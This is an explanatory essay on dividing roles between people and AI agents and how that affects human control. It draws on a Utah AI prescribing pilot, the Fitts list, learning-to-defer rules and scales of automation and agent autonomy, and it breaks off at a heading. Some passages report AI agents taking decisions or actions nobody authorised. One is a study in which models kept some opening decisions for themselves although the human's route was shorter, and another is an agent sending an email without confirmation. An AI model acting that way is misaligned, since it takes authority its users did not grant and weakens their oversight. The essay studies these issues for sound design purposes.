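# Dividing roles between people and AI agents, and what it does to human control

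## What a role is and what human control means

When people and AI agents work in one system, someone has to decide who proposes, who approves, who acts, who checks and who answers for the result. As early as the 1950s, engineers listed what people and machines each do better, for use in air traffic control. The same question now comes up in offices, laboratories and clinics, because programs can do a lot of work that once required trained people. The answer affects how well the work gets done and how much control people keep over it.

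A small medical pilot in Utah illustrates most of what is involved in dividing roles between people and AI. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year trial of an AI that issues first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the state had approved the scheme under physician oversight, with three stages of review. An adult patient verifies their identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Ten to fifteen minutes later, the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. The software can select only from a preapproved list of creams and other topical products, and anything stronger goes to a clinician.

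The company set out the stages in a blog post, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) covers most fully. For the first 100 patients, two physicians working independently must approve each prescription before the patient gets it (the approval stage). Then, for up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly (the full-review stage). After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect (the sampling stage). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one approving physician, daily reviews in the full-review stage and a weekly sample in the sampling stage. The company's post is the more first-hand source.

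### Functions, roles and delegation

The pilot is a socio-technical system, in which people, machines, rules and organisations together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. The software cannot get a tube of cream to anyone without a patient who takes usable photographs, a pharmacy that fills the order and a state office that has relaxed the licensing rules. Nolla's program is the artificial agent in this system, a machine or program that chooses and takes steps toward a goal without anyone telling it each step. Some writers use the term more widely. The first recommendation in Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) is to treat the whole network of artefacts and social practices as the agent, because anyone who looks only at the software loses sight of the people who test it, buy it and switch it on. That concern is sound, but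 using separate terms for the system and the program makes it easier to ask which part of the work the program does.

A function is a piece of work the system must get done, whoever does it, such as reading the photographs, choosing a cream, sending the order or noticing that the patient's skin has got worse. People can disagree sharply about which functions belong on the list. In another Utah pilot, the company Doctronic's AI helps to renew existing prescriptions. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that a licensed practitioner still authorises every request. Even so, in April the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme because, it said, a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. If the board is right, renewing a prescription includes reassessing the patient, and anyone who thinks of renewal as paperwork will leave that function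 out and assign it to nobody.

A role is a standing position in the system, made up of functions, the authority to decide, and responsibility for the result. Job titles often don't specify the authority or the responsibility. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) examine research systems that combine several AI agents under labels such as "planner" and "critic". A critic agent may find a flaw in an experiment but have no authority to stop it. They therefore describe each arrangement by stating separately what the activity is, who performs it, and who may turn its outcome into a decision. They also treat authority as specific to an action, so different participants can hold the rights to propose, start and stop an experiment.

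Five roles matter for control. The proposer suggests what to do, and the approver accepts or rejects the proposal. The actor carries it out, and the checker reviews what happened. The fifth role is to answer for the result, which means explaining it and remedying any harm. In the Utah pilot, the roles are divided as follows.

| Role | Approval stage | Full-review stage | Sampling stage |
|---|---|---|---|
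| Proposer | Nolla's AI | Nolla's AI | Nolla's AI |
| Approver | Two physicians, for each prescription | Nobody, for the single case | Nobody, for the single case |
| Actor | The app, once the physicians agree | The app | The app |
| Checker | The state, from monthly reports | The state, and a physician who reviews every case | The state, and a physician who reviews a 10% sample and all problem cases |
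| Answers for the result | Nolla Health | Nolla Health | Nolla Health |

After the approval stage, nobody approves individual prescriptions. Approval now applies to the list of permitted treatments and to each new stage, which the state must agree to in writing before it begins. Physicians check prescriptions instead of approving them. If the app makes an isolated mistake that causes no side effect or complaint, there is a 90% chance in the sampling stage that no physician ever looks at it. If the same fault affects ten prescriptions in a month, the chance that at least one of them is sampled is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10), and with 22 it reaches 90%. Sampling can therefore protect against a repeated fault, provided the reviewer recognises it, but it does little for a single patient who gets the wrong cream.

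Utah's officials draw the line between approving and checking in much the same place. On 24 November 2026 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted draft language for a law on clinical AI, which Nonalgorithmic summarizes in *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient, with authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking after the fact, and confirming that the system ran or that a form is complete do not count. Neither does an arrangement in which the output goes ahead unless the clinician steps in. By that standard, Nolla's pilot has meaningful review for its first 100 patients but no routine meaningful review afterwards. The draft would still permit such systems, but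 only under a temporary agreement with the state, which Nolla already has.

The step from the approval stage to the full-review stage is also where the company delegates prescribing. Delegation means giving an agent a task together with some authority to decide how to do it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, place the boundary, for clinical software, at the point where a system may carry out an action without a clinician authorising that case at the time. They classify a task and an action within a workflow rather than a product, so one program can sit on either side of the line. Nolla's does. The model, the list of creams and the face scan can all stay the same from one stage to the next, while the program's authority grows. (Engineers would call this a move up the levels of automation, a scale that runs from the person doing everything to the machine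 doing everything.)

Responsibility does not pass to an AI system along with authority. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which governs the pilot, Nolla is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs, or suggest that Utah endorses the product. Similarly, the overarching principle in Technology and Society is that human beings remain responsible for what an artificial agent does. Some philosophers fear a gap, in which a program learns as it runs and nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does. The article replies that any such gap would come from a human decision to release a system without knowing how it would behave. This argument places responsibility on whoever deploys the system, but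 it does not settle how much a physician who sees one case in ten should bear.

### Formal and real authority

A table like the one above can accurately record who has the right to do what and still mislead readers about who actually decides.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, the effective influence over what is decided. Suppose a manager has to choose a supplier. An analyst spends two weeks on the bids, drops all but two, and writes a page recommending one of them. The manager reads the page between meetings and signs. The manager has formal authority, but the analyst had most of the real authority. Nobody has broken a rule, and the manager was free to refuse, but refusing for a good reason would have taken knowledge that only the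 analyst had. As a rough test, if the manager would also have signed a page recommending the other bid, the analyst made the choice.

An AI agent can be in the same position as the analyst. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a participant that controls which evidence and alternatives reach the approver can shape a decision without having any right to make it. They describe Co-Scientist, a system in which AI agents generate and rank research hypotheses and a human scientist selects which ones to test in experiments. The scientist has the right to select, but how much selecting they really do depends on how far down the ranking they read and whether they ask what the agents left out.

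For Zheng and colleagues, approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Without these conditions, approval may become a formality, and the person giving it may be blamed for outcomes they could not control. Their framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested it in working laboratories. Still, the conditions are hard to dispute, and Utah's drafters reached a similar position. Nonalgorithmic reported that, under the draft, a review also doesn't count when the clinician is overloaded with cases, rushed, or too poorly informed to assess the output. A clinician in this position may have every formal right to say no but lack the real authority to do so.

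The distinction makes the pilot's agreement rate hard to interpret. Before each new stage, Nolla must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians. Physicians may agree because they studied the photographs and reached the same answer, or because they glanced at a plausible recommendation and accepted it. The figure could separate these cases only if the physicians wrote down their own choice before seeing the AI's, but the company describes them as reviewing a prescription that the AI has already generated. The target is also modest, since Nolla had already reported, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

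Formal authority can be uncertain too. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements for a pilot but not federal ones. Gerke asked whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed physician write a first prescription. Utah may have had only part of the authority it needed to grant this right.

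### Human control and how people lose it

As a working definition, people control a system when they can understand what it does, steer it, stop it and reverse its effects. The theory of meaningful human control adds that the system must respond to human reasons and that someone can fairly be held responsible for it. People can have some of the four abilities without the others, as in Utah.

Steering is fairly strong. The list of treatments is short, the pilot excludes severe acne, and every party to the agreement must sign any change to the protocol. The power to stop is strong for the programme as a whole, because the state can withhold its approval of the next stage, but weak for a single prescription once the app issues prescriptions directly. Reversal depends mostly on the drug. A patient can stop using a cream, and weekly check-ins give the company a chance to learn that something has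 gone wrong.

Understanding is harder to judge. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company sends monthly figures such as the number of patients and "any outcomes they've observed". A regulator who relies on such reports learns only about problems the company has noticed. The Utah Department of Commerce agreement also provides for data to go to outside auditors whom the office has vetted, which should help.

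Small numbers of patients also limit understanding. Another of the safety targets is zero serious adverse events. If none occur among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, since the usual 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of patients. With 500 patients, the bound falls to about 0.6%. Nobody expects an acne cream to cause serious harm at close to those rates, so the uncertainty hardly matters here. But Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the approach also shows promise for urinary tract infections and influenza. A wrong or missed treatment for those conditions can do more damage, so stages of the same size would give much less assurance.

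More human control is not always better. Each approval takes a physician's time, and Fadul argues for the pilot on the grounds that dermatologists should spend that time on melanoma. Zheng and colleagues also accept that mostly autonomous work may suit tasks that are bounded, low-risk and easy to verify. People can therefore give up a particular approval knowingly and for good reasons. The worrying cases are when they lose control they meant to keep, which a division of roles can cause in four ways.

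1. The approver stops deciding, and goes on signing what the agent has in effect settled.
2. People cannot resume the work, because the skills or the staff it needs have gone.
3. The agent leaves its role and takes steps that nobody authorised.
4. Many small delegations add up, each of them harmless by itself, until nobody can steer the whole.

There is no agreed way to divide functions between people and machines, a problem engineers call function allocation. The main views differ on the criterion. Some people allocate by ability, so they would ask whether the app or the dermatologist picks the better cream. Others start from authority and ask how much the app may do before a person has to approve. A third group designs for interdependence, so they would look at what information the physician and the app need about each other's work to catch each other's mistakes. Still others hold that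 the main question is who ought to decide, in which case a prescription might belong with a physician even if the app made fewer errors.

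## Giving each task to whoever does it better

The simplest way to divide work between a person and a machine is to give each task to whichever does it better. The case for this is strong. If software reads a certain kind of scan more accurately than radiologists do, a hospital that leaves those scans to its radiologists accepts that it will miss more tumours, and it owes its patients a reason. It also owes them a reason if it automates a task its staff do better to save money. Designers can also check the allocation by counting errors, and change it when the counts change.

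### The 1951 list and its warnings

Ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University gave the approach its classic form while the US government was planning a new air traffic control system. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) began with four possible arrangements: machines could do everything; machines could do everything while people watched, ready to take over; machines could do most of the work and leave some critical functions to people; or people could stay in primary control, helped by better displays and computers. To help planners choose, the group listed 11 respects in which either people or machines did better.

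| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
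| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Measurements supported some entries. When experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight and then showed them their instruments, the pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft. Other claims were, by the group's own account, little better than informed opinion. The group had little evidence that people may cope better with overload beyond the example of automatic telephone exchanges, which had broken down completely under loads where human operators would probably have put some calls through. The group compared people only with "present-day machines", since nobody could foresee what engineers would build later.

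Fitts and colleagues concluded that machines should, as a rule, monitor people, which is hard to reconcile with the common idea of having a person watch over an AI. They wrote that people with little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. Monitoring is one of the worst kinds of work for keeping people alert, yet a controller who has to take over in an emergency needs to know what the traffic was doing just beforehand, and so must stay alert even when nothing is happening. The group's precedent was the railways, which had long made people responsible for keeping traffic moving and relied mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions. If the group was right, allocating tasks by ability would often make the machine the checker.

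### Why the list lasted, and Jordan's reply

Engineers have criticised the Fitts list for decades but still use it. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) treat the list as a scientific theory and judge it by six criteria: whether its assumptions are plausible, whether it fits what psychologists know, whether people can understand it, whether it is simple, whether it describes existing systems, and whether it predicts new ones. They argue that it passes all six because it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that engineers automate a function when the machine does it better and otherwise leave it to people. Later models add workload, timing and teamwork, but they tend to apply only to narrow settings, and many have never been used outside the laboratory.

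De Winter and Dodou's argument defends Fitts's list better as a description than as advice. They read the list as an explanation of decisions engineers have already made, which should not guide new ones. A theory can correctly predict that engineers will automate whatever machines do better without showing that they should. Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

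Some entries on Fitts' list have held up. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) describes an experiment in which a person and a robot shared a physical task that required control of both position and force. Participants preferred to guide the position while the robot supplied the force, and they rated this as more useful and satisfying than doing both themselves. But nobody seriously disputed that machines are good at applying force. The entries on reasoning and judgment, which matter more for AI, have held up much less well.

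In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines. In a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote, Jordan accepted that the facts in every version of the list were correct. But to make the comparison, Jordan argued, engineers have to describe a person's work in terms that also fit a machine, such as speed and accuracy. Once they can do that, they can in principle build a machine that does the work better, so the method leads them to "design the man out of the system". Jordan thought designers should instead ask how to combine people and machines, which are complementary because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

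De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with abilities, such as improvisation and judgment, that nobody could describe mechanically. They add that an engineer can't use theories of complementarity to decide whether to automate a particular function, and that these theories are hard to test. The first reply has grown weaker as machines have acquired more of the abilities in the left-hand column. Fitts anticipated this in 1962, when he wrote that if we can't build a machine to match a person at some function, this only shows our ignorance of psychology. The second reply is still strong, because calling a physician and an app complementary does not settle which of them should choose the cream.

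### Refining the comparison

Machines don't necessarily do well what people do badly, though a two-column list comparing them can suggest otherwise. In *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (1983), Pulliam, Price and colleagues point out that people and machines are both good at sorting objects slowly by size, and that neither is good at weighing many competing values. With H. E. Price's decision matrix, described there but best known from a 1985 article, designers therefore score each function twice, once for how well a person would do it and once for how well a machine would. They then plot each function as a point on a graph, with human performance along the bottom and machine performance up the side.

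The point's position on the graph determines what to do. If the machine would be unacceptably bad, the person gets the function by default, and if the person would be, the machine gets it. If both would be unacceptable, as with flying an aircraft in the early days of aviation, designers should rethink the function or include it only as a last resort. If both would be acceptable but one is clearly better, the better one gets it. Around the diagonal, where the two do about equally well, designers can choose on other grounds, such as cost, workers' preferences or experience with proven designs. The team put no numbers on the axes because they did not think anyone could yet measure either quantity. They also allowed cost, law and preference to overrule the matrix anywhere on the graph.

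The matrix is part of a longer procedure that Price and Pulliam describe in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*. Designers first assign the functions for which they have no choice. A machine must perform a function if the environment would kill a person or if it requires faster reactions than any human has, and a person may have to perform it if it involves devising a strategy or deciding what an event means. Designers then divide the remaining functions by ability, check whether someone could do the resulting human job and would accept it, and repeat the process. Hardly anyone seems to have followed this procedure. Price and Pulliam's company searched the histories of recent US defence projects, where regulations required an allocation step, and found no case in which designers had allocated functions systematically across the whole system.

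Comparing one function at a time can also miss how functions affect each other. In an example from Pulliam and colleagues, an automatic device maintains the coolant level in a nuclear plant. When a small leak begins, the device replaces the lost coolant from reserves. The operators may notice nothing until an alarm sounds, and then call for more coolant when the reserves are already empty. Later critics went further, arguing that a machine never simply substitutes for a person, because automating a function changes the work around it.

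In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) compares kinds of behaviour instead of separate abilities. She takes three of them from the researcher Jens Rasmussen and draws her examples from flying. Skill-based behaviour is practised and automatic, like holding an aircraft at a set heading and altitude. Rule-based behaviour means picking the right procedure and following it, as when a warning light sends a pilot to the manual. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no procedure settles what to do, as when a captain decided in 2009 to land a failing airliner on the Hudson River. Cummings adds expertise, the judgment that people acquire by using their knowledge under very different conditions. A pilot who has handled many system failures has more expertise than one who has flown the same hours without any.

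Uncertainty usually increases as tasks move from skills to rules, knowledge and then expertise, which strengthens the case for giving them to a person. Skill-based tasks are therefore the best candidates for automation, as long as the sensors are reliable. Rule-based tasks are possible candidates if people have tested the rules well. For knowledge-based work, a machine can gather and filter the data, but when the work takes expertise, a person should lead and the machine should assist. Uncertainty can also make a simple-looking task hard to automate. Driving is mostly skill, but a driverless car may have to interpret a police officer's hand signals.

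Cummings wrote that true expertise was beyond computers "for now", and her example of a recent advance was an algorithm that recognised cats in unlabelled pictures with 15.8% accuracy. What computers can do has expanded a long way since then. Co-Scientist, the system that generates and ranks research hypotheses, does work that belongs near the top of her scheme. Her advice about uncertainty has lasted better, because even a very capable system will make mistakes if it has poor information about the case it is working on.

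### Deciding case by case

Fitts, Price and Cummings mostly allocate whole functions or kinds of task. A program can now make the comparison for each case, deciding some cases itself and passing the rest to a person. This technique is called learning to defer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces it to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. In 2018 Madras and colleagues began to model what happens after the machine declines, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag found a sound way to train the classifier and the deferral rule together.

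Let M(x) be the expected loss if the machine decides case x, H(x) the expected loss if the person does, and c the threshold for involving the person. The rule is to send the case to the person when

M(x) − H(x) > c

In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the machine defers to the person when it is expected to do worse than the person by more than a set threshold. The threshold stops the machine from deferring too often. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats it as a penalty for consulting an expert, so consulting is worthwhile only if the expert reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty.

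Suppose an office has 1,000 files to decide, 800 routine and 200 unusual. The machine gets 2% of the routine files and 30% of the unusual ones wrong. The person gets 6% of the routine files and 10% of the unusual ones wrong.

| Who decides | Errors on routine files | Errors on unusual files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Person alone | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| Perfect split | 16 | 20 | 36 |
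| Split, with a quarter of the unusual files sent to the machine by mistake | 16 | 30 | 46 |

The person is slightly better over the whole job, so an office that assigned it as a whole would give it to the person and make 68 errors instead of the 36 possible with a split. The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. Each unusual file sent to the machine by mistake adds 0.2 of an expected error, so the split beats the person working alone until 80% of the unusual files reach the machine. A routine file sent to the person by mistake adds only 0.04, so the office should favour the person when in doubt. If p is the chance that a file is unusual, the machine's expected error rate is 0.02 + 0.28p and the person's is 0.06 + 0.04p. With c at zero, the person should get any file for which p is above one in six.

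These figures depend on the person staying good at unusual files after giving up the routine ones, and Fitts and colleagues already worried that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose their skill. They also depend on the person or the machine being able to decide each file alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case in which neither can. The machine has a patient's vital signs, the human expert has what the patient said, and the right answer depends on both. Any rule for choosing between them is right at most half the time, while a model with both pieces of information is always right. In such cases, the person and the machine need to share information.

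Whoever applies the rule has considerable real authority, because the rule determines which cases a person sees. In learning to defer, the machine usually applies it. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) tested how four AI models used this kind of discretion when either they or a human could act first. Two of them, Qwen 3.8 27B and GPT 5.6 Sol, always acted themselves when their own route to the goal was shorter or equally short. When the human's route was shorter, they involved the human in 82.5% of opening decisions. This is close to what the rule recommends, but the models still kept the other 17.5% for themselves.

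### When cases look alike

The person can also be the one who sorts, and will make mistakes when different cases look the same. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study this problem for AI agents that act without anyone reviewing their choice. Someone who uses a shopping agent knows what they want and how urgently, but not the market trends. The agent knows the trends but only some of what the person wants. Cases that look alike to the person form a category, and the person must hand over the whole category or none of it. If they always choose whichever party does better on average in that category, the team's expected loss is

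the sum, over all categories C, of P(C) × min{H(C), M(C)}

where P(C) is the probability that a case falls in category C, and H(C) and M(C) are the person's and the machine's average losses there.

Greenwood and colleagues show that it can be a mistake for the designer to make the machine as accurate as possible across all cases. Their worked example has 16 equally likely cases in four human categories. Each case has a correct number, which could be the highest price worth paying, and the loss is the squared distance between the chosen number and the correct one. In one category the correct number is always 40, so the person is always right. In the other three it may be 0, 8 or 40, depending mostly on information that only the machine has.

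A machine built for all 16 cases has an average loss of 202 by itself, and the person alone has 204. If the person keeps the easy category and hands over the other three, the team's loss is 54.5. If the designer instead fits the machine only to those three categories, the machine does worse by itself, with a loss of about 268, but the team's loss falls to about 5.3.

Finding the best design for an agent that people delegate to is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly for every problem. Designers can instead watch where people use an agent, adjust it for those uses, and repeat. This often worked well in simulations, but it can get stuck on a design that isn't the best.

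The specialised machine also produces a larger loss in the easy category if the person mistakenly hands that category over. The loss is about 1,049, compared with 590 for the general-purpose machine, and nobody reviews the result. Greenwood and colleagues assume that people know whether the person or the machine does better in each category, perhaps from experience. That experience may no longer apply once the developer updates the agent.

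### When abilities change

The main weakness of allocation by ability is that each new model release can overturn the comparison. Suppose the office with 1,000 files installs a new version that gets 1% of the routine files and 8% of the unusual ones wrong. The machine alone would now make 24 errors, compared with 28 under the old split. Under this rule, the person who handled the unusual files would have no tasks left.

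Defenders usually answer that the principle holds even when the entries change. *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation*, a paper on nuclear plants, accepts that the contents of both columns will almost certainly change, but still describes the Fitts list as a useful starting point that has served as a basis for standards. Price and Pulliam's procedure also calls for designers to repeat the allocation as a system develops.

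Researchers on deferral have started to design rules that account for changes in performance over time. Mou and colleagues do this for human experts, whose abilities can change within hours. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, or about 110 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients. Their rule estimates an expert's current reliability from the expert's recent record. In tests with simulated experts, it outperformed rules that ignored time. However, the rule gets data on the expert only from the cases it passes on, so passing on fewer cases leaves less data for the estimate.

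Keeping the comparison current also takes data. To distinguish an error rate of 8% from one of 10%, the office would have to check about 3,200 unusual files for each party (at 5% significance and 80% power). It would need to go through 16,000 files to find that many, and the next version might well arrive first. A defender can fairly reply that such a small gap hardly matters, because it amounts to four errors per 1,000 files overall. That puts it in the middle band of Price's matrix, where cost and preference can decide. A gap as wide as 30% against 10% would show up after about 60 unusual files each.

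The reply is good if the only aim is to keep errors down, but it doesn't protect human control. The further ahead the machine gets, the stronger the case for giving it the work, much as Jordan feared. Anyone who wants a person to keep a function that the machine does better needs a reason other than performance.

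## Setting how much authority the machine has

One such reason is that people want to be able to step in when the machine gets something wrong, which they can do without keeping the whole function. A dermatologist who lets an app pick the cream can still approve each choice, veto it or review it afterwards, and each option gives the app a different amount of authority. On this view, designers should decide how much a machine may do before a person has to agree, and keep a person supervising whatever it does.

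This approach lets people use a machine's ability while keeping the final decision. It also makes the division of work more stable, because a new model with a lower error rate gains no authority until somebody grants it. Some evidence suggests that leaving the final step to a person can also help performance. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control of a targeting task with two degrees of automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled when to release the weapon. Participants tracked better with either degree of automation than with manual control, but they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

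### Supervisory control and the ten levels

In supervisory control, a machine does the work while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. It suited undersea work in the 1970s, when deep dives put lives at risk and no robot could do a whole job alone. An operator could guide a mechanical arm through unscrewing a nut, save the steps, and later press a button to have the arm repeat them. If something went wrong, the operator could take over by pulling on the control stick.

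In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Someone who only watches a screen is doing just the monitoring. Sheridan also warns that automation can alienate people from their work, for instance by eroding their skills or spreading responsibility until nobody accepts it.

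The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It has ten levels.

| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow |
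| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to tell the person |
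| 10 | The computer also determines whether to do the job at all |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for human control because it changes what happens when the person does nothing. If the supervisor is asleep or overloaded, the action doesn't happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Utah's draft law on clinical AI sets its threshold for meaningful review at the same point.

Official bodies adopted such scales. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US aviation regulator's design standard, lists levels of automation from high to low. Car makers and regulators use a six-level scale for automated driving.

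### A separate level for each part of a task

A single number is a crude description of a system that does several things. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. An air traffic system might collect radar data and predict conflicts with almost no human help, but leave the controller to choose which aircraft should turn.

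Designers pick a provisional level of automation for each stage and ask how it would affect the person. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest looking at mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency (checking a usually reliable machine too little) and loss of skill. Designers then consider how reliable the automation is, how much harm a wrong decision or action would do, and how easily the system fits with others. If the answers are bad, they change the level and repeat the process. A level can be acceptable on the first set of criteria but not on the second. A false conflict warning may distract a controller only for a moment, while a wrong turn carried out automatically could cause a collision, so the case for a high level is weaker for deciding than for analysing.

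Unlike a simple comparison of abilities, this procedure accounts for how the allocation will affect the person, but its criteria can conflict. Automating a decision may relieve an overworked controller but also make them less aware of the traffic, and the model provides no way to weigh one effect against the other.

A middle level of automation is not always a safe compromise. In an experiment with a dynamic control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that performance was worse when people and the computer generated options together than when either generated them alone.

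In the Utah pilot, the level changes only for deciding. It goes straight from level 5 in the approval stage, when physicians must agree first, to level 7 in the full-review stage, when they see every case afterwards.

The sampling stage involves several levels. Cases in the 10% sample are at level 7. Most of the others are closer to level 8, because a physician would learn about them only by asking. A case that the app itself flags for escalation resembles level 9, since the software determines what the physician hears about. Averaging the levels would be meaningless because they are only ranks. The scale fits sampling poorly because it describes one decision, whereas sampling is a rule about many. A 50% sample and a 1% sample would involve the same levels, but the larger one would give physicians a far better chance of noticing a fault.

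### Authority that shifts with the workload

The machine's level of authority can also change while people are working. Kaber and Endsley (2004) describe adaptive automation, which shifts control between the person and the machine over time to manage the operator's workload. Researchers had mostly studied adaptive automation separately from fixed levels, and according to Kaber and Endsley, nobody had systematically worked out which levels an adaptive system should use.

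Suppose an air traffic computer only suggests routes while a controller has eight aircraft. Once the controller has more than 15, the computer hands routine flights to the next sector by itself and reports afterwards. An event such as an engine failure, or signs that the controller's performance is slipping, could trigger the same change. Learning to defer sends a case to whoever is likely to handle it better, but here the same case can go to the controller or the computer depending on how busy the controller is.

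Under this arrangement, the machine gains authority just when the controller has the least time to supervise it. Letting the controller decide when to switch would keep formal authority with a person, but would add a task at the busiest moment. If the computer switches automatically, whoever chose the threshold of 15 has already decided when the machine gains authority.

### Levels for AI agents

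The same choice arises with AI agents, which can plan, search, write code and send messages in a single run. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role.

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Makes the plan and directs the work |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan and can take over any task |
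| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies what is missing, and approves or rejects |
| Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the activity log and can use an emergency off-switch |

In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to help them understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. If the user acts as a consultant, the agent might ask what they want from the final report. If the user acts as an approver, the agent would choose a format itself and ask only for a yes or no.

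Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. Developers can therefore limit an agent by removing tools as well as by requiring approvals.

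One proposal is for an outside body to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it on a set of tasks without help, then involve a user more and more until it reached a required score. This test doesn't quite measure autonomy as the levels define it. A poor agent designed never to consult anyone would belong at the observer level, but it couldn't be certified at that level because it would fail the tasks without help. The test could therefore understate the autonomy of agents that badly need supervision.

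*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's levels to classify companies' internal agents and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. But levels from different schemes are hard to compare. Approving every prescription is halfway up the 1978 scale and would be fourth of five on Feng's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents Feng's roles, which describe the user, alongside a scale whose roles describe the AI, so "consultant" means the user on Feng's scale and the AI on the other. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels using four dimensions of authority, and matches them only to approximate ranges on the 1978 scale.

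It may also be a mistake to give an agent the same level of authority for every task. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent, OpenClaw, for five everyday tasks and rate each task on scales from 1 to 5. When the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, the students' average ratings were 4.65 for wanting it to ask first and 3.10 for trust. When it identified which file to submit as a final assignment, the averages were 2.40 and 3.80, although the researchers had classed that task as having the highest stakes. The students could still catch a mistake about the file before submitting it, but they could not take back the email.

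All 20 students said the lack of a confirmation step was a risk in the email task. One had told the agent to send the message but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted without authorisation even though it did the work well. The email task was also rated least successful, at 3.70, so weaker output may explain part of the fall in trust. The tasks differed in several other ways too. The preferences of 20 students can't establish which approvals prevent harm, but they suggest that users want to set authority separately for each kind of action.

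### Delegation along a chain

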